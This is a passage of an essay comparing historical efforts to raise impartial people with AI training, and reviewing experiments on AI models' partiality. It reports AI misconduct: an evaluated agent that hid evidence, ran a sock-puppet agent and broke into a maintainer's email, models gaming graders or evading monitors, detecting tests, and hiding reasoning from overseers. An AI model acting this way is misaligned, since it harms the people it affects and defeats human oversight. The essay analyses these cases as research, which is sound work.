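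Partiality can also get into the rules. *Procedural (in)justice in children* reports that children choose procedures that favour their own group, so a rule that looks neutral may not be. Adults show some of the same bias. *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* tested an earlier claim that people more readily forgive a wrong by a member of their own group. It did not confirm that claim, but the 610 Americans in the study, sorted into meaningless groups, still favoured their own group.

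A training goal that favours a particular group does more damage than a biased headmaster, because even perfect teaching will produce the wrong result. The Soviet programme had this fault throughout, and the kibbutzim had a milder version. Godwin and the Mohists did not have it.

All four movements lacked a measure of how people treated outsiders when nobody was watching. Mozi and Makarenko both saw that private conduct was the real test, but neither found a way to apply it to large numbers of people. A coin flip makes this possible. Suppose a thousand pupils each flip a coin in private to decide whether a prize goes to them or to a child abroad, and 620 report that they won. About 500 should have won, so roughly 120 of the 500 losers lied. The school can't tell which pupils lied, so nobody has a reason to act more honestly than usual. It can repeat the test every year, or compare the result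 with that of a school that teaches differently. The test would stop working as soon as the authorities rewarded schools for good results, because teachers would then tell their pupils what to report.

| | Mohists | Godwin | Kibbutzim | Soviet "new man" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target** | Concern for everyone, alongside family duties | The greatest general good; later, family affection within limits | Good members who share and serve the nation | Loyal builders of communism, hostile to its enemies |
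| **Methods** | Argument, example of superiors, life in a disciplined order | Argument and free discussion; later also fiction and imagination | Children's houses, shared work and income | Schools, youth groups, heroes, pressure from classmates |
| **What was rewarded** | Agreement with superiors | Nothing by design; among readers, being in fashion | Work for the kibbutz and national service | Approved opinions and the success of one's own group |
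| **Who could leave** | Unclear; adults chose to join, and the order could expel them | Any reader | Any adult, but without a share of the property | Very few, apart from East Germans before 1961 |
| **How results were checked** | Reports to superiors | No checks | Everyday life together; later, outside researchers | Marks, discipline and public behaviour |
| **What ended it** | Unification of China and competition from rivals | Godwin's own doubts, then scandal and politics | Parents who wanted their children at home | Collapse of communist rule |

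None of the four movements both set out to include everybody and trained children throughout childhood, so we can't tell from their record what would happen if somebody did. The two that aimed to include everybody never had charge of a generation of children, and the other two, which had children for years, raised them to be members, comrades or citizens.

### Why do the same faults keep coming back?

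Defenders of the fixed-nature explanation can accept all of this and argue that such different societies made such similar mistakes because partial people design and run every programme. Party leaders who had just fought a civil war taught children to hate the other side. Kibbutz founders who wanted a state for their own people raised children to defend it. Organisers everywhere like praise and want results they can point to, so they reward what they can see and discourage people from telling them the programme isn't working. On this view, children might be able to grow up impartial, but adults will always be too partial to raise them that way.

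Competition between movements strengthens this reply. If one commune gives half its income to strangers and another with equal funds spends everything on its own members, schools and recruits, the second will probably be larger in fifty years, and more likely to have children to raise. Even if impartial founders are fairly common, the movements that raise a whole generation will tend to be those that put their own members first. The table fits this pattern, though four cases are too few to establish it.

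However, the reply replaces the claim that upbringing can't make people impartial with the claim that people won't organise the right upbringing. That obstacle is easier to get around, because partial people can set up procedures that restrain their own partiality, as a teacher does when she covers the names on her pupils' exams. Officials in Delhi made elite schools admit poor children, and the rich pupils became more generous, whatever their parents thought of the rule. The Mohists and Godwin presumably had the same human nature as everyone else, and they still set targets that left nobody out.

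Nobody has managed to keep such restraints in place for a whole childhood, when the organisers' own children would bear some of the burden. A parent may vote for a school that teaches equal concern for strangers, then change her mind when her son wants to give away his university fund. If enough parents react like that, they will vote to end the programme, as happened with communal sleeping, and an observer will have trouble telling whether the children could have become impartial.

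## Which of these causes would apply to an AI system?

A company that trains an AI system comes much closer to full control over what the system is exposed to and what it finds rewarding than any kibbutz or Soviet school did with a child, and it doesn't have to persuade parents. Whether this makes impartial concern easier to produce depends on why the human programmes fell short.

### Where a language model's habits come from

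A language model predicts the next word of a text using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, developers run enormous amounts of text through the model and adjust the weights so that it gives the actual next word a higher probability. The text may include a mother's letter to her son, a court judgment and a racist pamphlet, and the model gets better at continuing all three by learning how the people who write such things think and express themselves.

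*A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment* (2025) calls the result an "auto-complete engine", which fine-tuning turns into an assistant. Developers first train the model on examples of requests and good replies. Then the model writes pairs of replies, and people choose the one they prefer in each pair. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and its predictions serve as a reward. Further training makes replies with higher rewards more likely. Developers also reward results that a computer can check, such as a program that passes its tests.

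Suppose a user asks a model whether to spend a bonus on a holiday or give it to a flood appeal. After pretraining, the model could answer like a travel agent, an aid worker or a cynic. If the people who compare replies slightly prefer the ones that tell users they deserve a rest, fine-tuning on their choices will make that answer more common, even though nobody decided it should be.

### No cousins, but a human library

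The fixed-nature explanation is about human motivation, and much of it doesn't apply to a model. Kin selection can't have made a model favour its relatives, because it has none. A model also never became attached to a nurse, and it has no baby that it might want to raise at home instead of in the children's house.

But an AI system learns from text written by people who have all these attachments. Most of them love their own children best, and many think their own country is usually in the right. A model that predicts their words well may therefore be partial by default. Developers can change the text or train the model to be less partial. But fine-tuning may change only the kinds of answer it drills, just as lessons that made left-handed children write with their right hands didn't make them right-handed at other tasks.

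Developers also avoid the problem of self-selection, because models don't choose whether to join or leave a training programme. Developers can train a model twice, changing one part of the training, and then test a thousand copies of each version on the same dilemma. This comparison was impossible with the Pioneers, because nobody could raise the same child twice. However, developers reintroduce selection when they choose which version to release. If a company trains twenty versions and picks the one that scores highest on a test of concern for strangers, it may pick the one that is best at recognising tests.

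### Pleasing the grader

The training-process explanation applies to AI with few changes. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback at OpenAI, gave the Hinton Lectures in November 2026. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, he and the host, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, warned that this training rewards a system for scoring well and not for genuinely helping people. Field adds that systems are learning to game the grading.

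Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the person who maintained the software got in the way, the agent hid the evidence, set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to support it, and broke into the maintainer's email. The agent treated a person as an obstacle to its task, though we can't tell from one case how often this happens.

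*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses when training would encourage such behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gets 10 points for completing a task and loses 20 if a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If it keeps the rule, it succeeds 40% of the time and averages 4 points. If it breaks the rule, it always succeeds, so it scores higher on average as long as the monitor catches fewer than 30% of violations. Developers can improve the monitor, but more training can also make the agent better at evading it. Baum adds that an agent that can tell safety lessons from ordinary tasks may learn to obey the rules only in the lessons.

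An AI system can also behave well for the wrong reason. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward seeking. Reward hacking is unintended behaviour that scores well. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), for example, an agent playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Reward seeking means working out what would score well and then doing it. A reward-seeking model might consider faking its test results, conclude that a grader would notice, and do the work properly. It is then like the teacher who marks exams fairly only because an inspector re-marks a sample.

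Toddlers who got toys for helping helped less once the toys stopped, but this probably has no close counterpart in AI. A model can't use its reward for anything. The score only changes the model's weights, and those changes remain after the scoring ends. Praise did the toddlers no harm, but it is no safer for a model than any other reward. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became known for flattering its users, and lecture slides from UC San Diego compare this to TikTok recommending more of what people have already liked.

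Mozi and Makarenko wanted to know how people behaved when nobody was watching. Developers can watch a copy of a model in private as often as they like, but the model may detect the test. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying in a lecture that "AI systems, when tested, can become aware that they are being tested." He added that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for. Soviet citizens did this because they feared punishment, while a model may do it simply because such behaviour scored well in training. In either case, the trainers may wrongly conclude that the training worked.

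Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. In an interview summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that no single approach yet has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than they are. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. That forecast also depends on how quickly AI improves and how governments respond, so evidence that models exploit flaws in their grading supports only part of it.

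### Who chooses what the AI is for?

Developers could also repeat the mistake of the kibbutz founders and the Communist Party by aiming at something narrower than everyone's good. An AI company has customers, investors and a government to satisfy. If a student asks an assistant to improve her scholarship application, she won't want it to hold back because a poorer student has also applied. Helping her may still fit an impartial standard, as a parent's help with algebra can, if the other student has an equally good assistant. If only the richer student can afford one, the impartial argument for helping her is much weaker.

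A narrow target would matter more in an AI than in a commune. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told 80,000 Hours that if a few companies each ran millions of copies of their best systems, about ten minds would "get to decide almost everything". Competition makes it harder for a company to choose a broader target or train more carefully. Christiano described developers who continue despite known problems because someone else would do the work if they stopped, and warned of a "race to the bottom". He has an interest in the matter because he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though his advice to slow down would not obviously help OpenAI's business.

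Outside events would also affect an AI system differently. The Mohists needed living members, but a model can outlast the company that made it because anybody with the weights can run it. That is also a weakness, since thieves could fine-tune an impartial model to serve their own side, and Christiano told Patel that the leading companies' security is not strong enough.

### The lever and the fur coat

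So far the comparison has treated training an AI as a kind of upbringing. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who proposed building a "child machine" and educating it. *Formal Raising* (Plump, 2026) builds on recent work arguing that a model should acquire moral values along with its abilities from the beginning, rather than in a final stage. *Raising AI* (Shah, 2026) borrows the parental practice of giving independence in stages, starting with strict rules, then moving to explanation and negotiation, and finally to partnership. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in an interview quoted in *How to Raise Your Artificial Intelligence*, calls caregiving a potentially powerful metaphor but adds that nobody is close to raising AIs as if they were humans.

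Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) argues that a loving upbringing would not make an AI kind unless the AI was built to respond that way. The title comes from a science fiction plot in which a captain takes the lever that makes an enemy ship pass through asteroids and installs it on his own ship. A real lever would do nothing there, because the machinery it controls is still on the enemy ship. Yudkowsky considers loving parents a lever of this kind. Children respond to kindness with kindness because evolution built that response, just as some animals grow a thicker coat in cold weather because they inherited a way to sense cold and respond to it. That mechanism is more complicated than always growing a thick coat. A machine designed only to make paperclips would still aim only to make paperclips, however lovingly it was raised.

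Yudkowsky also uses the Soviet Union as evidence. He writes that "you can't raise self-less humans", because no known childhood triggers selflessness in people. The Soviet record is too weak to support this. Soviet schools rewarded loyalty and approved opinions, so children who would have responded well to an upbringing in selflessness never had one. And the German mentors did make children somewhat more generous. But Yudkowsky's conclusion about AI requires only that a child brings something to its upbringing that a machine might lack, so it doesn't depend on the Soviet case. Few people would dispute that premise, which he illustrates with the example of sending a lizard to college.

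In a 2022 conversation with Yudkowsky that the two later published, the blogger Scott Alexander asked why most children punished for stealing learn "don't steal" and not just "don't get caught". He suggested that a five-year-old might be so bad at stealing that he always gets caught, decides never to steal, and doesn't reconsider when he is older and cleverer. If so, an AI might acquire honest habits in the same way while it was still weak. Yudkowsky replied that the Soviets had tested this view of learning and refuted it, but the Soviet case again doesn't support so strong a conclusion. He also argued that people inherit parts from which a conscience can be built, and that AI training methods would not reproduce those parts.

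The human genome can hold only a short list of instructions for building the brain. Yudkowsky estimates that it holds about 750 megabytes, that 90% of this is junk, and that a tenth of the rest wires the brain. That leaves 7.5 megabytes to guide the growth of a brain with 100 trillion connections. Commenters on *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* asked why engineers, who already specify how a network learns and what it gets rewarded for, could not write something equivalent. The question is reasonable, but nobody yet knows what they would have to write.

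Language models have also changed the argument since 2008. *Alignment is proven tractable* argues that most earlier work assumed nobody could convey human values to a computer, and that this is no longer true. A model can now explain why a rescuer might hesitate between Fénelon and his own mother. The post calls the problem tractable but not solved. A model could understand people's values very well without sharing them, as a confidence trickster does.

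Scott Viteri's *Nature < Nurture for AIs* (2023) argues that for a sufficiently capable AI, the training data and procedure matter more than the machine's design. Viteri imagines training that resembles a human childhood in every relevant way. A critic replied that learning to predict the internet is nothing like a childhood. A baby can't ignore hunger, and somebody has to feed it, but if developers gave such a system a signal meaning "I am hungry", it would learn to ignore the signal, because hunger doesn't help to predict the next frame of a video.

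### What parents can't reward

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has a different explanation of why children often don't turn out as their parents hoped. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), he accepts that genes predict adult personality much better than ordinary differences in parenting do. He thinks this follows from the view that we learn our goals from rewards during our lives, though many people think the two conflict. His reason is that the rewards that matter are inside the child's head, and genes influence what each child finds rewarding.

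In Byrnes's illustration, a boy enjoys thinking defiant thoughts, and the enjoyment may reward him 3,000 times a day, always immediately and for the defiant thought itself. His parents praise him a few times a day. They can't see what he is thinking, they sometimes praise him after misbehavior they didn't notice, and he may not even like the praise. When he grows up, he keeps learning, now from friends, work and marriage, and drops habits that were rewarded only at home.

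The Soviet attempt may have failed because the party controlled prizes and punishments but not what children enjoyed. This explanation doesn't require children to be incapable of selflessness. AI developers, by contrast, write the reward function themselves, as Byrnes points out in a comment on Yudkowsky's conversation with Alexander. They can also freeze the weights before release, so that a model doesn't keep learning from its surroundings as school-leavers do. But Byrnes adds that developers probably won't be able to read a system's thoughts perfectly, so they may reward a bad thought behind a good answer, as parents do. Systems that keep learning after release would also lose the advantage of frozen weights.

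If Byrnes is right about where rewards come from, it matters how much of human partiality the genome specifies. Alex Turner's *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) argues that it can't specify much directly. Before training a network, engineers can't write a program that detects when it is representing trees, because they don't know where in the network that concept will end up. The genome has the same problem with the concept of family. It could connect a detector for cute faces to the eye, where the nerve cells are in predictable places, but it couldn't easily build a detector for thoughts about one's family, because those thoughts depend on concepts the brain has yet to learn.

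A critic replied that older parts of the brain do respond to learned ideas, because imagining a dangerous-looking man with a weapon can cause physical fear. Turner doubted that this extends to abstract concepts. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) argues that the genome is neither a blueprint nor an algorithm. That is a reason to be wary of measuring its information in megabytes and of making firm claims about what it can specify.

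Turner's view fits the evidence that family feeling depends on cues such as growing up together. It is also mildly encouraging for AI, because it implies that fairly simple rewards, combined with the right experience, can produce lasting concern for other people. But the same rewards, combined with similar experience, also seem to produce favouritism.

### Does kindness need family love first?

Mencius's remark that Heaven gives living things one root suggests a more basic worry about AI. If benevolence develops from love for parents and siblings, a mind that never loved anyone in particular may have nothing to develop it from. Godwin came to a similar view of human beings, and many rescuers of Jews remembered having close families, which gives that view some support.

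Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) is about a hypothetical AI that learns as a brain does, not about today's language models. Byrnes thinks people have inborn rewards for seeing friends happy and enemies suffer, for winning the approval of people they like, and for provoking people they don't. On this account, human sympathy is partial from the start, much as Mencius thought. But an engineer could keep the sympathy and the wish for approval and leave out the responses to enemies, which no parent or commissar could do with a child.

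This would not be enough to produce impartial benevolence. The system would need to recognise whose feelings count, and Byrnes worries that it might ignore human beings or lavish resources on teddy bears. Sympathy alone might lead a powerful system to strap everyone to tables and drip heroin into them. The wish for approval is supposed to prevent this by making the system respect what people want, but it may work only between equals. Byrnes reports that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. That might not restrain a system clever enough never to get caught. Byrnes doesn't settle whether the wish for approval would still work in such a system, but he points out that some people try to act in ways that Jesus, or even a cartoon character, would approve of, though neither will ever expose them.

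Others doubt that an AI needs anything like human feelings. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's virtues can have quite different foundations from ours, as long as they produce safe behaviour in every dangerous situation it actually meets. That is a reasonable answer to a worry about safety, but it doesn't fully answer Mencius, because a system could avoid every harm and still do nothing for a stranger who needed help. *Alignment ideas inspired by human virtue development* notes that in people, freedom from attachment seems to go with acting out of joy, love or compassion. If so, compassion may not need continuing attachment, though people who reach that state were presumably once attached to their mothers.

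The human evidence shows at most that family love is the usual route to wider concern in creatures that start life as helpless babies. It doesn't rule out other routes. Language models complicate the question because they have no families but have learned from millions of descriptions of family love. Developers could test whether those descriptions matter by training two small models on the same text, but leaving out of one model's training the letters, novels and diaries in which people love their relatives. If both models then treated strangers equally well, kind conduct at least would not depend on such descriptions.

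## What have experiments found about impartiality in AI models?

Several groups of researchers have put thousands of questions to AI models to find out whom the models would save, believe or buy from. Models usually treat people alike when the question allows that answer. When they have to choose, they show preferences, some of them alarming, but these change with the wording of the question and the task it is part of.

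### Ten Americans for one Japanese

The best-known results come from *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes. A model had to answer "A" or "B", with no option to state indifference. The researchers asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, because some models pick the same letter whenever they are indifferent. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000, but it reliably chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging the two orders counts the repeated "A" as an even split between the car and the money.

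They used these choices to estimate a utility for each outcome, which is higher the more often the model chooses that outcome. They then fitted a curve for each group of people, *U* = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*, where *N* is the number of people, *a* is how strongly utility depends on that number, and *b* is how much the model favours that group.

Suppose that *a* is 1 for both Japanese and American lives, and that *b* is 2.3 for Japanese lives and 0 for American lives. One Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3, because ln(1) is zero. The utility of *N* American lives is ln(*N*), which reaches 2.3 when *N* is about 10. One Japanese life is therefore worth about ten American lives, which is roughly the exchange rate the researchers found for GPT-4o. They also found that it would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class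 American.

These ratios are easy to misread, because they depend on *a* as well as on favouritism. If *a* were 0.2 and the gap between the groups only 0.46, the exchange rate would still be ten to one. But a model with these values would save one Japanese person over one American only 63% of the time, compared with about 95% for the first model, assuming the same randomness in their choices (a variance of 1 for each outcome). A mild preference produces a large exchange rate when a model hardly distinguishes between saving one person and saving ten. Such a model would make bad rescue decisions, but more because it neglects numbers than because it favours the Japanese.

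### What happens when the question changes?

Forcing a model to choose may create some of the ranking. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale, which forced it to favor one side, it ranked some countries above others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option for every pair.

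GPT-4o's answers express an impartial standard when the options allow it, and the forced choices show how it breaks ties. This tie-breaking matters in jobs where an AI has to choose. An AI that advises a charity can report that two appeals are equally urgent, but one that dispatches the only free ambulance has to send it somewhere. Over thousands of calls, a slight preference for one district would lead to deaths unless someone had told the AI to break ties at random.

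The task around the question matters too. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, ran a smaller version of the experiment with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4. They told each model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or gave it no task, and let it reason before it chose. The broad order of outcomes hardly changed across these five settings, but the exchange rates between outcomes did. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was about 2.5 times the lowest. The dollar value a model's choices put on a human life typically varied by a factor of almost two.

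In the school essay setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for none of them with a news article, a Reddit post or no task. Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether the model's preferences changed or only its prediction of what the user wanted to read. A pupil assigned an essay on machine rights might also argue for something she doesn't believe. Either way, a developer who had tested the model only with questions and no writing task would have missed this ranking.

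The instability varies between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked outcomes about human life in nearly the same order in all five settings, with a correlation of at least 0.96 between any two. For the Chinese model Qwen3, the lowest correlation was 0.42. Some models may therefore have fairly settled rankings of lives, while others mostly produce a new one in each setting. But the list of outcomes mixed deaths with single years of life, and a model that always put deaths first would look fairly stable even if its ranking of regions changed between settings.

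It is also unclear whether these preferences affect what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models produce better work when an outcome they rank highly is at stake, such as saving people from a favoured country. In 8,400 blind comparisons between work done for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes, the ranking made no detectable difference to quality. This is mildly reassuring, but a model that always does its best would give the same result, even if it favoured some people when choosing between them.

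The Center for AI Safety, where most of the *Utility Engineering* team worked, now applies a similar method to newer models in its *AI Values Dashboard*. The dashboard ranks prominent people, companies and countries by the forced choices of models such as Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. Most of its questions are about whom a model trusts, would work for, or would like to see gain influence. Someone who cared equally about everybody would still give a ranking on these questions, since some people use influence better than others. Only one question, "Who do you care about more?", is directly about partiality. The scoring also leaves out refusals, so a model that declined to answer that question 90% of the time would still get a ranking based on the other 10%.

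### Equal shares or the most good?

In medical dilemmas, models are often more even-handed than people. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) describes a test in which 19 model configurations and a group of human participants decided who should get a kidney. One patient had never engaged in harmful behaviour and the other had. People tended to favour the first patient. Most of the models decided at random nearly every time, and models that reason before answering chose the first patient in only 9.4% of their responses. The models rated the patients' responsibility differently when asked about it, but this difference rarely affected who got the kidney.

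*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) similarly reports that 11 models put justice above the patient's benefit when the two conflicted. They usually treated justice as equal distribution, and less often as giving more to those in greater need.

This is impartial in Bernard Gert's sense, but it can conflict with benevolence. Suppose a hospital has ten doses of a drug, with eight patients who need it in one ward and two in another. Giving each ward five doses treats the wards equally but leaves three patients untreated and three doses unused. A developer who rewarded a model for looking fair could easily produce this kind of impartiality, because a grader can check whether shares are equal much faster than it can check who benefited.

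### Blue group, green group

Models show something like people's tendency to favour groups that an experimenter has just invented. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) asked 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, and showed them seven other participants all giving the same wrong answer. Without group labels, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time. When the researchers told a model that it and the other seven belonged to Group Blue, the rate rose to 16.4%. When they said the other seven belonged to Group Green instead, it fell to 4.2%.

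The labels "AI" and "human" had a different effect. Models followed a wrong majority of AI assistants 17.4% of the time and a wrong majority of humans 11.8% of the time. The rate for humans was not significantly different from the rate with no labels, so the models gave more weight to other AIs without giving less to humans. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training to please people may keep models from discounting humans as they discounted Group Green. They also note that a model may assume unlabelled participants are human.

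Models followed a wrong majority from their own group more often when a single dissenter from the other group gave the correct answer (21.4% of the time) than when no one dissented (16.7%). In a company where agents from several suppliers check one another's work, a correct warning could therefore do harm if it came from another supplier's agent.

Asking the models to reason step by step first removed most of these effects. With reasoning, they followed an unlabelled wrong majority 6.7% of the time, and only the blue and green labels still made a small difference. If the same holds for larger models, a bias that shows up in quick answers may matter less in careful ones. The experiment measured whom models believe, not whom they care about, so a model that trusts one group's answers too much may still treat everyone's interests equally.

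Other studies find favouritism that depends on the identity a model has taken on or the language it is using. *Truth or Tribe* (2026), which studies in-group favouritism among agents playing assigned characters, cites earlier evidence that language models have social identity biases much like people's. *Same question, different history* (2026) found that models give a country's inventors and discoverers more credit when someone asks in that country's language. The odds ratio was 1.49 for languages written in the Latin alphabet and 2.20 for those in other scripts. If a model named a claimant in half of its answers in other languages, it would name him in about 60% of its answers in his own language if that language uses the Latin alphabet, and about 69% if it uses another script.

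These models seem to favour whichever country the listener probably comes from, unlike a patriot, who favours the same country whoever is listening. That could be flattery, or it could reflect what people have written in each language. In either case, if two neighbouring peoples disagree about a border, the same model could give each an answer that leans their way.

### Do models favour their own kind?

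Models now help choose between products, job applicants and research papers, so a preference for text written by AI could cost people money. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito, Davis and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open models two advertisements for the same product, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which they would recommend to a client. GPT-4 chose its own advertisement 88% of the time. Human research assistants who compared the same kinds of advertisement chose GPT-4's 28% of the time.

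The comparison with people matters because models might simply write better advertisements. Better writing may explain the result for scientific abstracts, where the human assistants also preferred GPT-4's version 60% of the time. In an expanded study that the team published in 2025, five models both wrote and judged. All five chose the model-written product descriptions more often than human judges did, by 26 to 59 percentage points.

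A later analysis suggests that this preference reflects a shared taste in prose rather than loyalty to other AIs. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed the 2025 data to test whether each model especially favored its own writing. On average, a model chose its own text 1.9 percentage points more often than its general tastes would predict, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The analysis would almost certainly have detected an effect of five points. All five models favored GPT-4's product descriptions, choosing them between 77% and 95% of the time.

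The judges also never learned who had written what, so their bias is more like an employer's preference for a certain accent than like nepotism. It is still unfair, but it mostly benefits people who use models to write. A potter who writes her own advertisement, for example, will lose customers to one who has a model write it. The models in these studies are now old, and newer ones may have different preferences.

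Models may also bargain differently with a person than with an AI. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had models play both roles against opponents described as human or as AI. Behaviour varied between models but was predictable from the size of the stake and the type of player. A difference by type of player doesn't alone show favouritism, since a good bargainer should expect people and machines to respond differently to a low offer.

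### A chimpanzee as clever as a person

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, the dilemma of the two sinking boats. Even when the choice was between one person and a hundred dogs, the models saved the person almost every time, far more often than American adults or children had.

A second test makes this harder to interpret. In it, a human and a chimpanzee are dying of the same illness, there is only enough medicine for one, and the instructions describe each as having high or low mental abilities. People favoured the human in every combination. When the two had equal abilities, all seven models answered that it would be equally right to save either. When the chimpanzee had the higher abilities, five of the seven favoured the chimpanzee.

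Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively conclude that models give more weight to mental capacity than to species. This is less partial in one way, but it is not equal concern, because nearly all the models also favoured a more able human over a less able one, much more strongly than people did. Godwin's second reason for saving Fénelon, that he had more worth than his servant, was similar. The test may also have pushed the models towards this answer, since it gave almost no information about the patients except their mental ability.

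Other tests in the same research found conventional attitudes toward animals. When the researchers asked four models to continue phrases about killing or eating animals, the models went along about 59% of the time for pigs, cows and chickens, but refused 95% of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins. A larger set of models judged remarks about using animals for fur morally wrong almost twice as often as remarks about eating them. These differences follow Western custom more closely than any obvious difference in how much the animals suffer, so the models probably learned them from human writing.

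### Training a character

Most of these experiments tested models as their developers had released them. Some developers also try to give a model a particular character. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the values it wants the model to have and which it uses in training. Anthropic asks Claude to care about the people it talks to and about humanity as a whole, and to weigh harm to third parties and the interests of animals and other beings that might matter morally.

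Claude is not meant to serve everyone equally. If it negotiates the price of a car for a buyer, it should be honest and considerate towards the seller but not represent the seller's interests. On political questions, it should be fair to all sides, as a judge or civil servant would be. This is close to Godwin's later position that partial conduct is acceptable within limits set by an impartial standard. Such a target is harder to test than strict equality, because a tester has to decide how much favour towards the buyer is too much.

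Anthropic has measured how the values Claude expresses differ between languages and between models, each of which had slightly different character training. It places responses on scales, such as one from emotional warmth to rigour. This could help connect changes in training to changes in character. But such scales don't measure impartial concern, because a model can be equally warm to two users and still give one of them worse advice.

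Outside researchers have also tried character training. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya and colleagues trained three open-weight models to take on 11 characters, including a humorous one, a deeply caring one and a malevolent one. The trained characters were harder to dislodge with hostile prompts than characters the models had only been told to play. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a stable character, though training would make a bad character just as stable. The tests didn't measure whether the caring character cared as much for a stranger as for its user.

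Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that AI agents working as alignment researchers had reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, with better methods than 28 experienced researchers had suggested. The failures included deception and sycophancy, which mainly wrong the person a model is talking to, so a model could stop doing both and still be unfair to everybody else. But the result suggests that agents could probably find ways to reduce favouritism if someone built a good measure of it.

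Mazeika and colleagues came closer to teaching a model whom to favour. They had one model play American citizens, using ages, jobs and incomes from census data, and recorded how groups of six simulated citizens voted on thousands of choices between outcomes. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to make the same choices. Its political bias fell, and the change carried over to choices it had not seen in training.

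That shows that fine-tuning can change these preferences, but the target was the opinion of one country. An assembly of Americans might well value American lives above Japanese ones, and a model that copied it would do the same. In Amartya Sen's terms, its impartiality would be closed. An assembly drawn from the whole world would be fairer to foreigners, though it would still leave out animals and people not yet born. The citizens were also simulated by a language model, which may have given them some of the preferences the training was meant to remove.

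### Does the character hold?

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then sometimes responded to unrelated questions by giving malicious advice or arguing that AIs should enslave people. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class on security. The code was the same in both cases, so the model seems to have learned from what the code implied about its writer.

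If that is right, small choices in training could make a model more or less impartial. For example, a travel company might train a model to steer customers towards its own hotels without telling them. The model could learn only to do that, or it could learn to put its employer's interests above other people's in general. Training a model on examples of fair dealing in one area might likewise make it fairer in others, but the experiment doesn't show this, because harmful and helpful lessons may not spread equally well.

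The changes that Trhlik and colleagues found between a school essay and a news article are evidence that trained values don't always carry over even to ordinary tasks. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, and Jotautaitė and colleagues warn that this could have made recent models look kinder to animals than they are.

One safeguard has been to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In May 2026, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might get worse as models improve. In December 2026, the institute reported that oversight was already getting harder. Frontier models increasingly solve difficult problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what the reasoning shows when asked to.

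Developers can get around part of this problem with a test that doesn't rely on a model's explanations. Suppose a shop uses a model to handle refunds. Testers mix 10,000 invented requests into its ordinary work, identical except that half use French customer names and half use Nigerian ones. If the model approves 63% of the first group and 60% of the second, the gap is very unlikely to be chance. No single request looks like a test, so the model has little reason to act differently than usual. Like the private coin flip, this test can reveal unfairness across many decisions without showing which ones were unfair. It would miss a model that cared about none of the customers but refused both groups at the same rate.
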